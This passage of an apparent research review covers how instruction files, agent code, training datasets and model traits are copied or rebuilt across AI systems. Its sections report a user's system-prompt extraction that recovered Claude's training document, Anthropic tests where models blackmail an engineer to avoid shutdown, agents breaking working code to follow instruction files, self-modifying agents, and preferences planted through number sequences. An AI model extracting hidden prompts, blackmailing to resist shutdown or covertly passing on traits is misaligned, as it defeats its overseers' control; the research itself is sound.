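A long passage that matches word for word is good evidence that two files share an origin, but it doesn't show that either project copied the other. Two files that open with Claude Code's standard line are more like siblings, because both got the line from the /init command. If one project improves its file, the next project that runs /init doesn't get the improvement unless Anthropic adds it to the command. Selection therefore has little chance to build on improvements when files are created this way.

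Apart from standard wording, the agent writes the draft anew from the project's code, and the result depends on the model. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) generated files with Codex's built-in command, which includes a request for an overview of the code. An AI judge found an overview in 99 percent of the files from GPT-5.2 but only 36 percent of those from the smaller GPT-5.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run with Claude Code's command, included one every time. A model's habits can thus make files from unrelated projects look alike.

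Reconstruction also loses specifics. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini generate instruction files using retrieved text, then compared 278 parts of them with what developers had written. The generated text fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4 percent of cases, partly preserved it in 61.2 percent, and omitted the content in the rest.

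Instruction files also resemble each other because projects follow the same published conventions. Among files with rules about commit messages, 36.7 percent required a structured format such as Conventional Commits, a public standard. Two projects can adopt the same standard without either having seen the other's file.

The census would miss many copies. If one project copied a paragraph from another and nobody else used it, the paragraph wouldn't count, because the threshold was three owners. Paraphrases and passages reworded after copying don't count either. A popular project may also have copied from a repository with fewer than 1,000 stars, which the census didn't cover.

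Research on skills suggests that adapted copies can greatly outnumber exact ones. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills. A check for identical files found 20,016 redundant skills, while a detector for renamed and partly rewritten copies found 81,427. On a labeled test set, 95.2 percent of the pairs the detector flagged were real matches. The ratio may be quite different for instruction files, which are tied more closely to one project. The census figure of 3.4 percent probably underestimates how many projects share text, but it may still overestimate how many copied from one another.

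### How the files grow

People and agents had edited 81.8 percent of the instruction sets after creating them, and 82.4 percent of the sets with a generator signature. Less prominent projects may neglect their files more. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of such configuration files had never changed.

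Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had earlier studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where coding agents were already in use. Depending on the agent, 59 to 67 percent of the files had changed in more than one commit. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. The researchers also read 100 later commits, of which 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and at most 19 deleted any.

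*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226 percent over the file's recorded history. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. After a rewrite, the files grew again, faster than before.

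Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to delete it. This fits the finding that instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged, when rules that go out of date should become more likely to be deleted. An experiment with AI maintainers supports the explanation more directly. The maintainers had to work out hidden requirements from feedback and write a prompt that met them. After 51 rounds, their prompts had 211.3 percent more instructions than a reference prompt. When they could attach comments recording the reason for each instruction, the excess was 1.4 percent, and the prompts met the same share of requirements. Zarzycki found that 74 percent of directives in real files had no stated reason.

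Instructions thus pass much more faithfully within a project than between projects. Each new version of a file usually keeps most of the previous version word for word, including instructions whose purpose nobody remembers.

### Do the files change what agents do?

A copied instruction file affects an agent's work only if the agent acts on it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones. The agents attempted both sets with no instruction file and with a generated one, and attempted the smaller set with the developers' own files too. Compared with no file, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percent on the larger set and 2 percent on the smaller one, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files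 did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also increased costs by 20 to 23 percent.

The agents still followed many of the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found savings instead in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median amount of generated text fell by 16.6 percent. They didn't systematically check whether the code was correct. The choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement about cost, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a version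 of GPT-5.2, and its costs rose. But Lulla and colleagues used only small tasks and only files that described the project's structure and conventions, which may have spared the agent some searching.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with and without context files on up to 17 tasks, scoring 288 runs. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3 percent of runs without a file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex passed in 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since even a true difference of 30 points would have been detected only 57 percent of the time. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. On that project, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it. Khatri noticed this difference only when looking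 for explanations afterward, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

Code can pass its tests under many conventions, so success rates are a poor way to detect inherited habits. Xu and Wu tested the conventions directly by building 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed one convention and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might record messages in a log while the file called for printing them. For each of the 16 kinds of convention, they also swapped the code's convention with the file's, so that a model's own preferences could not favor the file overall. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

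The agents' choices matched the file in 90.1 percent of cases and the existing code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the project's tests in 17 cases. A rule pasted in from an unrelated project could presumably do similar damage.

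The effect also depended on the other instructions. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation, and repeated the runs. With the project files unchanged, 91.4 percent of choices now matched the code.

Compliance looks less reliable in ordinary projects. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used automatic checks to compare 2,053 instructions with commits that agents had made. Agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3 percent in none. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and only 71 percent of the checks in a sample measured the instruction correctly, so some of the apparent noncompliance is probably measurement error. The study also had no comparison group without instruction files, so agents might have done some of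 what the files asked anyway.

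## Agent code and training datasets copied between systems

An agent includes, besides any instruction files, an ordinary program, often called a scaffold or harness, that sends text to the model and carries out the commands it returns. The program runs as written whichever model is attached. If it cuts off long outputs, for example, no model it runs will receive the missing part. A training dataset can be copied just as exactly, but its contents have no effect until someone trains a model on them, and each document's effect on the weights then depends partly on the other documents used in training.

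### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. The agent consists of a Python program and a language model whose weights never change. At first the program has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

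Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to its program.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child. The original stays in the archive.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

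The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 before it has any children and 0.05 after nine. A childless agent that solves only 20 percent has nearly the same weight, 0.047, so weak agents keep some chance of reproducing. That chance matters because the best agent's line of descent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

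After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. The full test gives the fairer estimate, because luck probably raised the score of an agent chosen as the best of many on a small set of tasks.

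The archive and the self-editing both contributed to the SWE-bench score. It reached only 23.0 percent when the system kept just the latest working agent, 39.0 percent when the first agent wrote all the changes, and 39.7 percent when the system always chose the best agent as the parent. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

A child agent inherits its parent's code exactly, except for the lines the parent edits. One such edit let the file tool show selected lines and replace a single passage instead of a whole file. But only 51.3 percent of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. A small change to a program can leave it unable to reproduce, so in Godfrey-Smith's terms the fitness landscape is not very continuous.

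### What the 2026 successors changed

Researchers wrote the step that decides what a DGM agent should improve next, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step part of the program that agents can edit. In coding, the change brought no clear benefit over DGM. The new system's score on the full Polyglot test rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent.

It helped much more on other kinds of task. On the task of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the new system's median test score rose from 0 to 71 percent, while the original DGM's stayed at 0. Part of the rise came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent couldn't do. A DGM that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59 percent, which was not significantly different from the new system's score.

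The researchers then moved evolved programs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each program had one part that does tasks and another that writes improvements. After 50 rounds, the gain was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they moved both parts, 0.62 with only the improving part, 0.10 with only the task-solving part and 0 with neither. The improving part had acquired features such as a record of past scores and stored notes on what had worked.

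Inheriting a program seems to help mostly by making improvement faster. When the part that makes the improvements could keep changing, the score after 200 rounds was 0.64 with an inherited program and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that was not significant.

Another successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changes the evidence that agents use when they edit themselves. It sometimes shows a failing agent the log of an agent from another lineage that tried the same task. The failing agent works out from the log what the other agent did better and writes its own version, without receiving the other agent's code. Each lineage therefore copies its own program exactly but rebuilds the traits it takes from other lineages.

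This system raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, compared with 74.6 percent when the researchers removed the comparisons between lineages. The size of the difference between the two final scores is uncertain because the researchers had few repeated runs.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to genetic recombination. Two children of one parent agent independently added different features. One could read a command's complete output, and the other received feedback on whether a command had succeeded. A later descendant had both features. A program can contain both functions without weakening either, whereas averaging two models' weights weakens traits that only one of them has.

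Separately evolved programs can also arrive at similar solutions. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) compared agent code evolved for different programming languages and found moderate overlap in general working practices but almost none in the commands and file locations used to carry them out. Shared practices are therefore weak evidence that two programs have a common ancestor, much weaker than shared lines of code would be.

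### Running evolved code with another model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the DGM's improvements depended on the model used during the search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes in both the SWE-bench and Polyglot searches. It also did the SWE-bench tasks, but o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the Polyglot tasks. The researchers then ran the first and best programs with other models, without changing the programs' code further.

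| Test | Model running the code | First program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results offer little support, because a gain of just over one point is about three tasks out of 225. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even the first program scored higher than the best program with o3-mini. The Polyglot changes may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

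In a later test, Liu and colleagues evolved a program with a Qwen3.6 model, raising the model's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3 to 78.3 percent. The same program raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0 to 66.7 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0 to 75.0 percent. Sharing the code narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the three models from 23 points to 12, but in the DGM's SWE-bench test the gap grew from 4 points to more than 26. Giving different models the same code therefore doesn't reliably make them perform alike.

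*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) evolved a program with GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. The program raised the model's score on 89 tasks by 7.3 points at that setting, but by only 2.3 points, or about two tasks, when the model reasoned less or more. It also improved results with three other models.

Differences that small can arise without any change in the code. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same program twice with the same model, and the program solved 33.95 percent of tasks the first time and 31.79 percent the second.

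The gains vary between models partly because of how agent programs work. A better file-editing tool makes the same edit for any model that calls it correctly, but it raises a model's score only if the model uses it and had been failing because it lacked such a tool. Agent programs also contain prompts, which models respond to differently, as with the persona files.

### Fifty models trained on the same text

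Training several models on the same dataset shows how much of their behavior the dataset determines. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The runs at each size differed in their random starting weights and in how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into training sequences. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data order.

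At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar in almost every run, and the models improved at about the same points in training. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' internal activity, and these classifiers did about equally well across runs.

Individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance:

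κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, pₑ is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. Models with nearly the same score can therefore get different questions right.

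Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, probably because the models were making the same wrong default choices. The models were also small and did no better than guessing on several tests, so some of the later disagreement may come from questions they couldn't answer. Larger models might agree more.

Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias, but they didn't test that explanation separately. Two of the ten largest models were the clearest exceptions to the general agreement between runs. Their training error jumped suddenly, and they ended with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights had departed from the usual pattern well before their accuracy fell.

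Training on the same dataset thus reproduced general skill quite reliably, but not particular answers, and occasionally a run went wrong. *TokenPrint* showed, by comparing favored words, that the data still leave a recognizable mark on a model's output.

### Datasets built from other datasets

Developers also copy the smaller datasets they use for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a specialist. *OpenDataArena* (2025) found that few of these datasets are entirely new and that most belong to a dense network of reuse. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mapped part of this network. Starting with 83 popular datasets, AI agents traced each one's sources through its documentation, papers and code pages, which produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links.

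Mathematics datasets had the longest lines of descent, averaging 2.92 steps, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose datasets. The competition mathematics collection hendrycks_math contributed directly to 19 later datasets, and the school mathematics collection GSM8K contributed to 14. NuminaMath, which drew on both, became a source for 13 more.

Datasets derived from earlier ones are often only partial copies. Developers tend to keep the questions but have a new teacher model write the answers, so a faulty question can pass unchanged through several generations of datasets while its answer changes each time.

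Reuse can also duplicate examples within a dataset. Open-instruct-v1 included both a collection and a larger one that already contained it, so 46.48 percent of its entries were redundant under a test that required the instruction, input and output all to match exactly.

A more serious inherited error involves Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems for testing models. If a model trains on test questions, its score may rise without any general improvement in mathematics. The DeepScaleR-Preview dataset contained 79.48 percent of the Omni-MATH problems, and Big-Math-RL-Verified contained 57.97 percent. Caco-1.3M drew on both datasets and so took in 37.95 percent of the problems, although its developers never added Omni-MATH itself. The contamination was only partly passed on, since more than half of the Omni-MATH problems in DeepScaleR-Preview must have been lost before reaching Caco-1.3M.

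Li, Shang and colleagues traced links between datasets, not which models trained on them, so they show how test questions could reach several model families but not how much any model's score rose as a result. Their method also misses sources that developers don't disclose. The agents that read the documentation can make mistakes, although people checked the least certain links.

### Goblins in the fine-tuning data

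A verbal habit in OpenAI's models shows how a quirk can pass through training data to a later model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies after the release of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

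The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI scored the model's replies and trained it to produce more like those that scored well. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the scoring favored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other replies to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit grew at almost the same relative rate without it.

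OpenAI then found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company describes a feedback loop in which rewarded replies contain the habit, developers reuse some of those replies as training examples, and the next model shows the habit more readily. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

An arbitrary detail like goblins is good evidence of inheritance, because most users' questions give a model no reason to mention them. But OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the affected examples. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have trained the habit into it directly as well. The case strongly suggests inheritance through data but doesn't show how much of the habit came that way.

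OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Its search of the data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. Filtering by word works only when the trait is visible in the text, but a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, such as sequences of numbers.

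### A changed line and a changed document

Changes to a line of code or a document can both be copied exactly into every later version. The changed line usually has the same local effect wherever it runs. For example, a tool that replaces one passage in a file will do so in every descendant that keeps the tool. The line's effect on the agent's overall success is less predictable, as the tests with different models show.

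A changed document may have no noticeable effect. The Pile has more than 700 tokens for every weight in the largest PolyPythias model, far more than the model could store word for word. If a developer corrects an error in one document, other documents may still contain it, and a dataset as repetitive as open-instruct-v1 may include an identical copy of the uncorrected document. Examples in a small fine-tuning set can leave a clearer trace, as they did in the model families that Ogawa and colleagues built.

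A changed line of code is also easier to test than a changed document in a training dataset. A developer can run the agent before and after the code change, and in the DGM experiments one evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing a changed document directly means training the model again. Two training runs can disagree on many answers even when their data are identical, so developers would need several runs with each version to detect a small effect. In practice, they can select among individual code changes, but with training data they can usually select only among whole datasets or large groups of examples.

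## The Claude training document recovered from a model's weights

Most training documents can't be read back out of a model, but in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss recovered one from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released. Weiss was trying to get the model to show its system prompt, and some of its replies included a section labeled "soul_overview". Weiss followed this lead and obtained a text of about 14,000 tokens that describes the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

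### From suspected invention to confirmed document

Weiss generated one reply ten more times, and the only difference was a dropped parenthetical, according to the account Willison (2025) quotes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Gizmodo reported that Reddit users had obtained snippets with identical wording. These matches suggested that the model had not invented the text. Invention had seemed the most likely explanation at first because Claude models had a record of making up the opening sections of their system prompts.

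Agreement between replies doesn't prove that the document was real, because a model can strongly prefer one wording even for something it made up. According to Willison, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document. Askell wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model trains to reproduce given examples. Askell described most of the recovered versions as "pretty faithful" but not always completely accurate, and didn't say how many errors they contained.

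Askell also said that Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc" and that Claude had clearly picked this up. Because the nickname is arbitrary, its appearance in the first replies Weiss received is good evidence that Claude inherited it.

### Why the published constitution can't serve as the original

On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published a successor to this document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times that of the recovered text. Askell had said in December that work on the document was continuing, and Opus 4.5 could not have learned sentences that Anthropic wrote after training it. A reader who mistook the constitution for the original would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had lost 60 percent of the text.

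The opening pages show the same problem on a small scale.

| Recovered text | Published constitution |
|---|---|
| "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| "This isn't cognitive dissonance" | "We don't think this is a contradiction" |
| "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |

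Anthropic probably made all three changes. The first reads like a deliberate restatement of the company's mission. The third is less clear, since a model might also swap "overtly" for "explicitly" when reproducing a sentence imperfectly. Distinguishing the editors' changes from the model's errors would require comparing the recovered text with the version used in training.

Matching passages are more informative. Both texts contain the same passage of about 30 words on why Anthropic prefers safety-focused companies to be at the frontier, ending with the parenthetical "(see our core views)". The recovered text was circulating seven weeks before the constitution appeared, so the model must have learned this wording from an earlier draft. Adding up all the matching passages would give a minimum for how much of the draft the model reproduced exactly, but no estimate of the error rate in the rest.

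The constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier models had some part in writing the text that Anthropic uses to train later ones. Similarly, an agent that edits its own persona file changes what its successor will read.

### How training can return a text word for word

Training on the Claude document changed the model's weights, but unlike a persona file, the weight file did not contain the sentences as readable text. The model could recite the document only by generating it again token by token, so this is a case of reconstruction.

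The result can still be nearly identical to the original, because training raises the probability of each next token in the text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p at every step and the software samples from the model's probabilities, the chance of reproducing n tokens without an error is pⁿ. For 50 tokens, this is 60.5 percent when p is 0.99 and 0.5 percent when p is 0.9. For 14,000 tokens, even when p is 0.9999, the chance is only about 25 percent, with 1.4 errors on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces the text exactly if the correct token ranks first at every step.

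When the probabilities are this high, the model tends to reproduce the exact wording of the source, including any mistakes. Copying and reconstruction then give almost the same output, although the processes differ. This makes them harder to tell apart here than in the case of weight files or loosely imitated habits. In the earlier equation, c can be close to 1 for one document and much lower for everything else the same model learned.

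### How much text models memorize

Researchers call this memorization. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The paper also measures how much of entire books four commercial models would reproduce, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text.

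For the first Harry Potter novel, the share recovered was 95.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent with Grok 3 and 4.0 percent with GPT-4.1. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the experiments across eleven books under copyright recovered 10 percent or less.

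Larger models memorize more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights reproduced 1.21 percent of *The Great Gatsby*, and the one with 70 billion reproduced 20.91 percent. The amount of memorization measured also depends on whether near-exact copies count. For one passage in the same paper, the probability of an exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a continuation within five edits of the original was 82 percent. The most likely version only left out a full stop, but a test that requires an exact match would record the passage as not memorized.

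The Claude document entered training later than most of a model's text, so memorization of later-stage data is the closer comparison. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, generate a million texts, then searched for the nearest match to each among the 939,000 examples from its fine-tuning. They found very few matches when they compared the texts character by character, and at least ten times as many, by their conservative estimate, when they compared them by meaning.

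One of these matches contains both copying and rebuilding. The training example was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with a worked solution whose exponents had lost their formatting, so 6⁴ appeared as 64. The model reproduced the question, the correct answer and the damaged solution, but made up four new wrong answers. The damaged exponents are strong evidence that the solution came from this example or a duplicate of it. Without such a detail, a match in meaning is harder to interpret, because two school arithmetic questions can be very similar by chance. Barbero and colleagues also chose the threshold for a match by hand.

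Memorized text can also pass to another model. When Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on text generated in this way, it did about as well on most tests as one fine-tuned on the original data, though it scored 0.50 rather than 0.66 on following instructions. They note that distillation may therefore partly train the student on the teacher's own training data.

### Repetition and other causes

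Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in a review of earlier work, and larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a comparison in which models generated ten times as much memorized text when trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

Researchers disagree about how memorization grows with the number of copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, cites a finding that it rises with the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. The survey cites another study in which memorization rises more than proportionally and rarely repeated text is seldom memorized. Near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact copies, according to work by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that *Merlin* summarizes.

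Repetition probably explains the recovery of the Claude document too, though Anthropic hasn't said how often the text appeared in training. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution says that Claude uses it to write many kinds of training data, including material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and rankings of possible replies. If Anthropic used the earlier version in the same way, Opus 4.5 may have trained on the same sentences many times, whole or in fragments.

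*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen them verbatim. The completions in its own replication were 25 tokens long, and some of the text was boilerplate, which is easy to predict. This could explain a stock phrase in the Claude document, but it is very unlikely to explain 14,000 tokens.

The timing of the repetitions may also matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorization in Pythia-1B, a small research model, happened early in training.

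Developers can also prevent verbatim recall by changing how they train a model. The developers of the open model Apertus planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in its training data and trained it with Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens when scoring the model's predictions. The model gets no practice at predicting those tokens, so a long recitation tends to go wrong when it reaches them. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the largest Apertus model, given 500 tokens of a planted passage, reproduced the next 500 no better than the baseline.

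### Reciting the document and acting on it

A model that can recite a code of conduct may not follow it, and a later section describes a small model that recites facts it can't use. Anthropic warns in its announcement that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether models that have learned the constitution also behave better.

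Researchers trained models on documents that other models had written about the constitution, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. They asked the trained models for facts about the constitution and for their views on open-ended questions, and placed them in a fictional scenario where an AI agent can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers to the open-ended questions and to blackmail less. In the best case, a large set of documents combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

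Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly internalized the constitution. The correlation between recall and behavior is only weak evidence for this, because some models had trained more on such documents than others, and the extra training could have improved recall and behavior separately.

Other results from the same work show that a model's recall of the constitution doesn't always match its behavior. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, improved recall without improving the open-ended scores, and the researchers can't yet explain why. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Opus 4.5, the model from which Weiss recovered the document, still showed this gap. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of what these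 models had learned was apparently knowledge about a character called Claude, which they didn't always apply to themselves.

Good behavior can also pass to a model without the document's text. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. In the last step, a model rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Training Sonnet 4 on these conversations reduced its average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios, including the blackmail one, from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent, so using the constitution to rewrite the replies had a large effect.

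The content of the examples mattered more than their resemblance to the test. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The model had to generalize from particular cases to a trait, and the reasons narrowed down which trait the cases illustrated.

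Askell and colleagues describe how a model could follow a rule perfectly and still acquire a trait that nobody wrote down. They worry that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the user, the model would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

Nobody has published the comparison that would show how much the document contributed to Opus 4.5's behavior. The model never misbehaved in the scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues used, but Anthropic had changed several other parts of its safety training at the same time. Any well-trained assistant would also show much of the behavior that the document prescribes, such as honesty.

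Anthropic has since developed a test that partly avoids this second problem. *Constitutional Adherence* describes giving an AI investigator 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to differ from what a well-behaved model would usually do. The investigator builds scenarios that force the tested model to choose between following the constitution and doing the usual thing, and each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3. A high score would still not show how much of the behavior came from the text and how much from the rest of Claude's training, which Anthropic tries to keep consistent with the constitution.

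Models from other companies are also becoming less useful as a comparison. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi expects the published text and discussion of it to enter the training data of later models, including other companies' models. One of those models might then recite the constitution, or act on it, without any training on Claude's outputs.

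## A preference passed on through number sequences

A model can also acquire a trait from training text that never mentions that trait. In the best-known example, a model that favors owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to favor owls too. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described and named this effect.

### From owls to numbers and back

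The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student many differently worded questions about its favorite animal.

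In a replication by Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for owls continued the sequence 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298.

Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers the original model generated without the owl prompt. They needed the control because training on any list of numbers might change how a model talks about animals. Only students of the owl-loving teacher came to favor owls. The researchers found the same pattern with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

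The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favorite animal in 87 percent of answers. A student trained with all its weights free to change did so in 3 percent.

Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, which contradicts the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that LoRA itself produces the effect. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was a poor substitute for new lists, except with small adapters. Their explanation is that small adapters and large datasets both favor simple changes to the model that fit all the lists over memorizing individual lists, and that a preference for one animal is a simple change.

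The 87 percent is also close to a best case. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, that gave the most transfer. When they instead picked the rate at which students best predicted new lists, as a developer normally would, students acquired little preference for owls or dogs. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect also weakens or disappears when the system prompt at testing differs from the one in training, for example by calling the model ChatGPT instead of Qwen.

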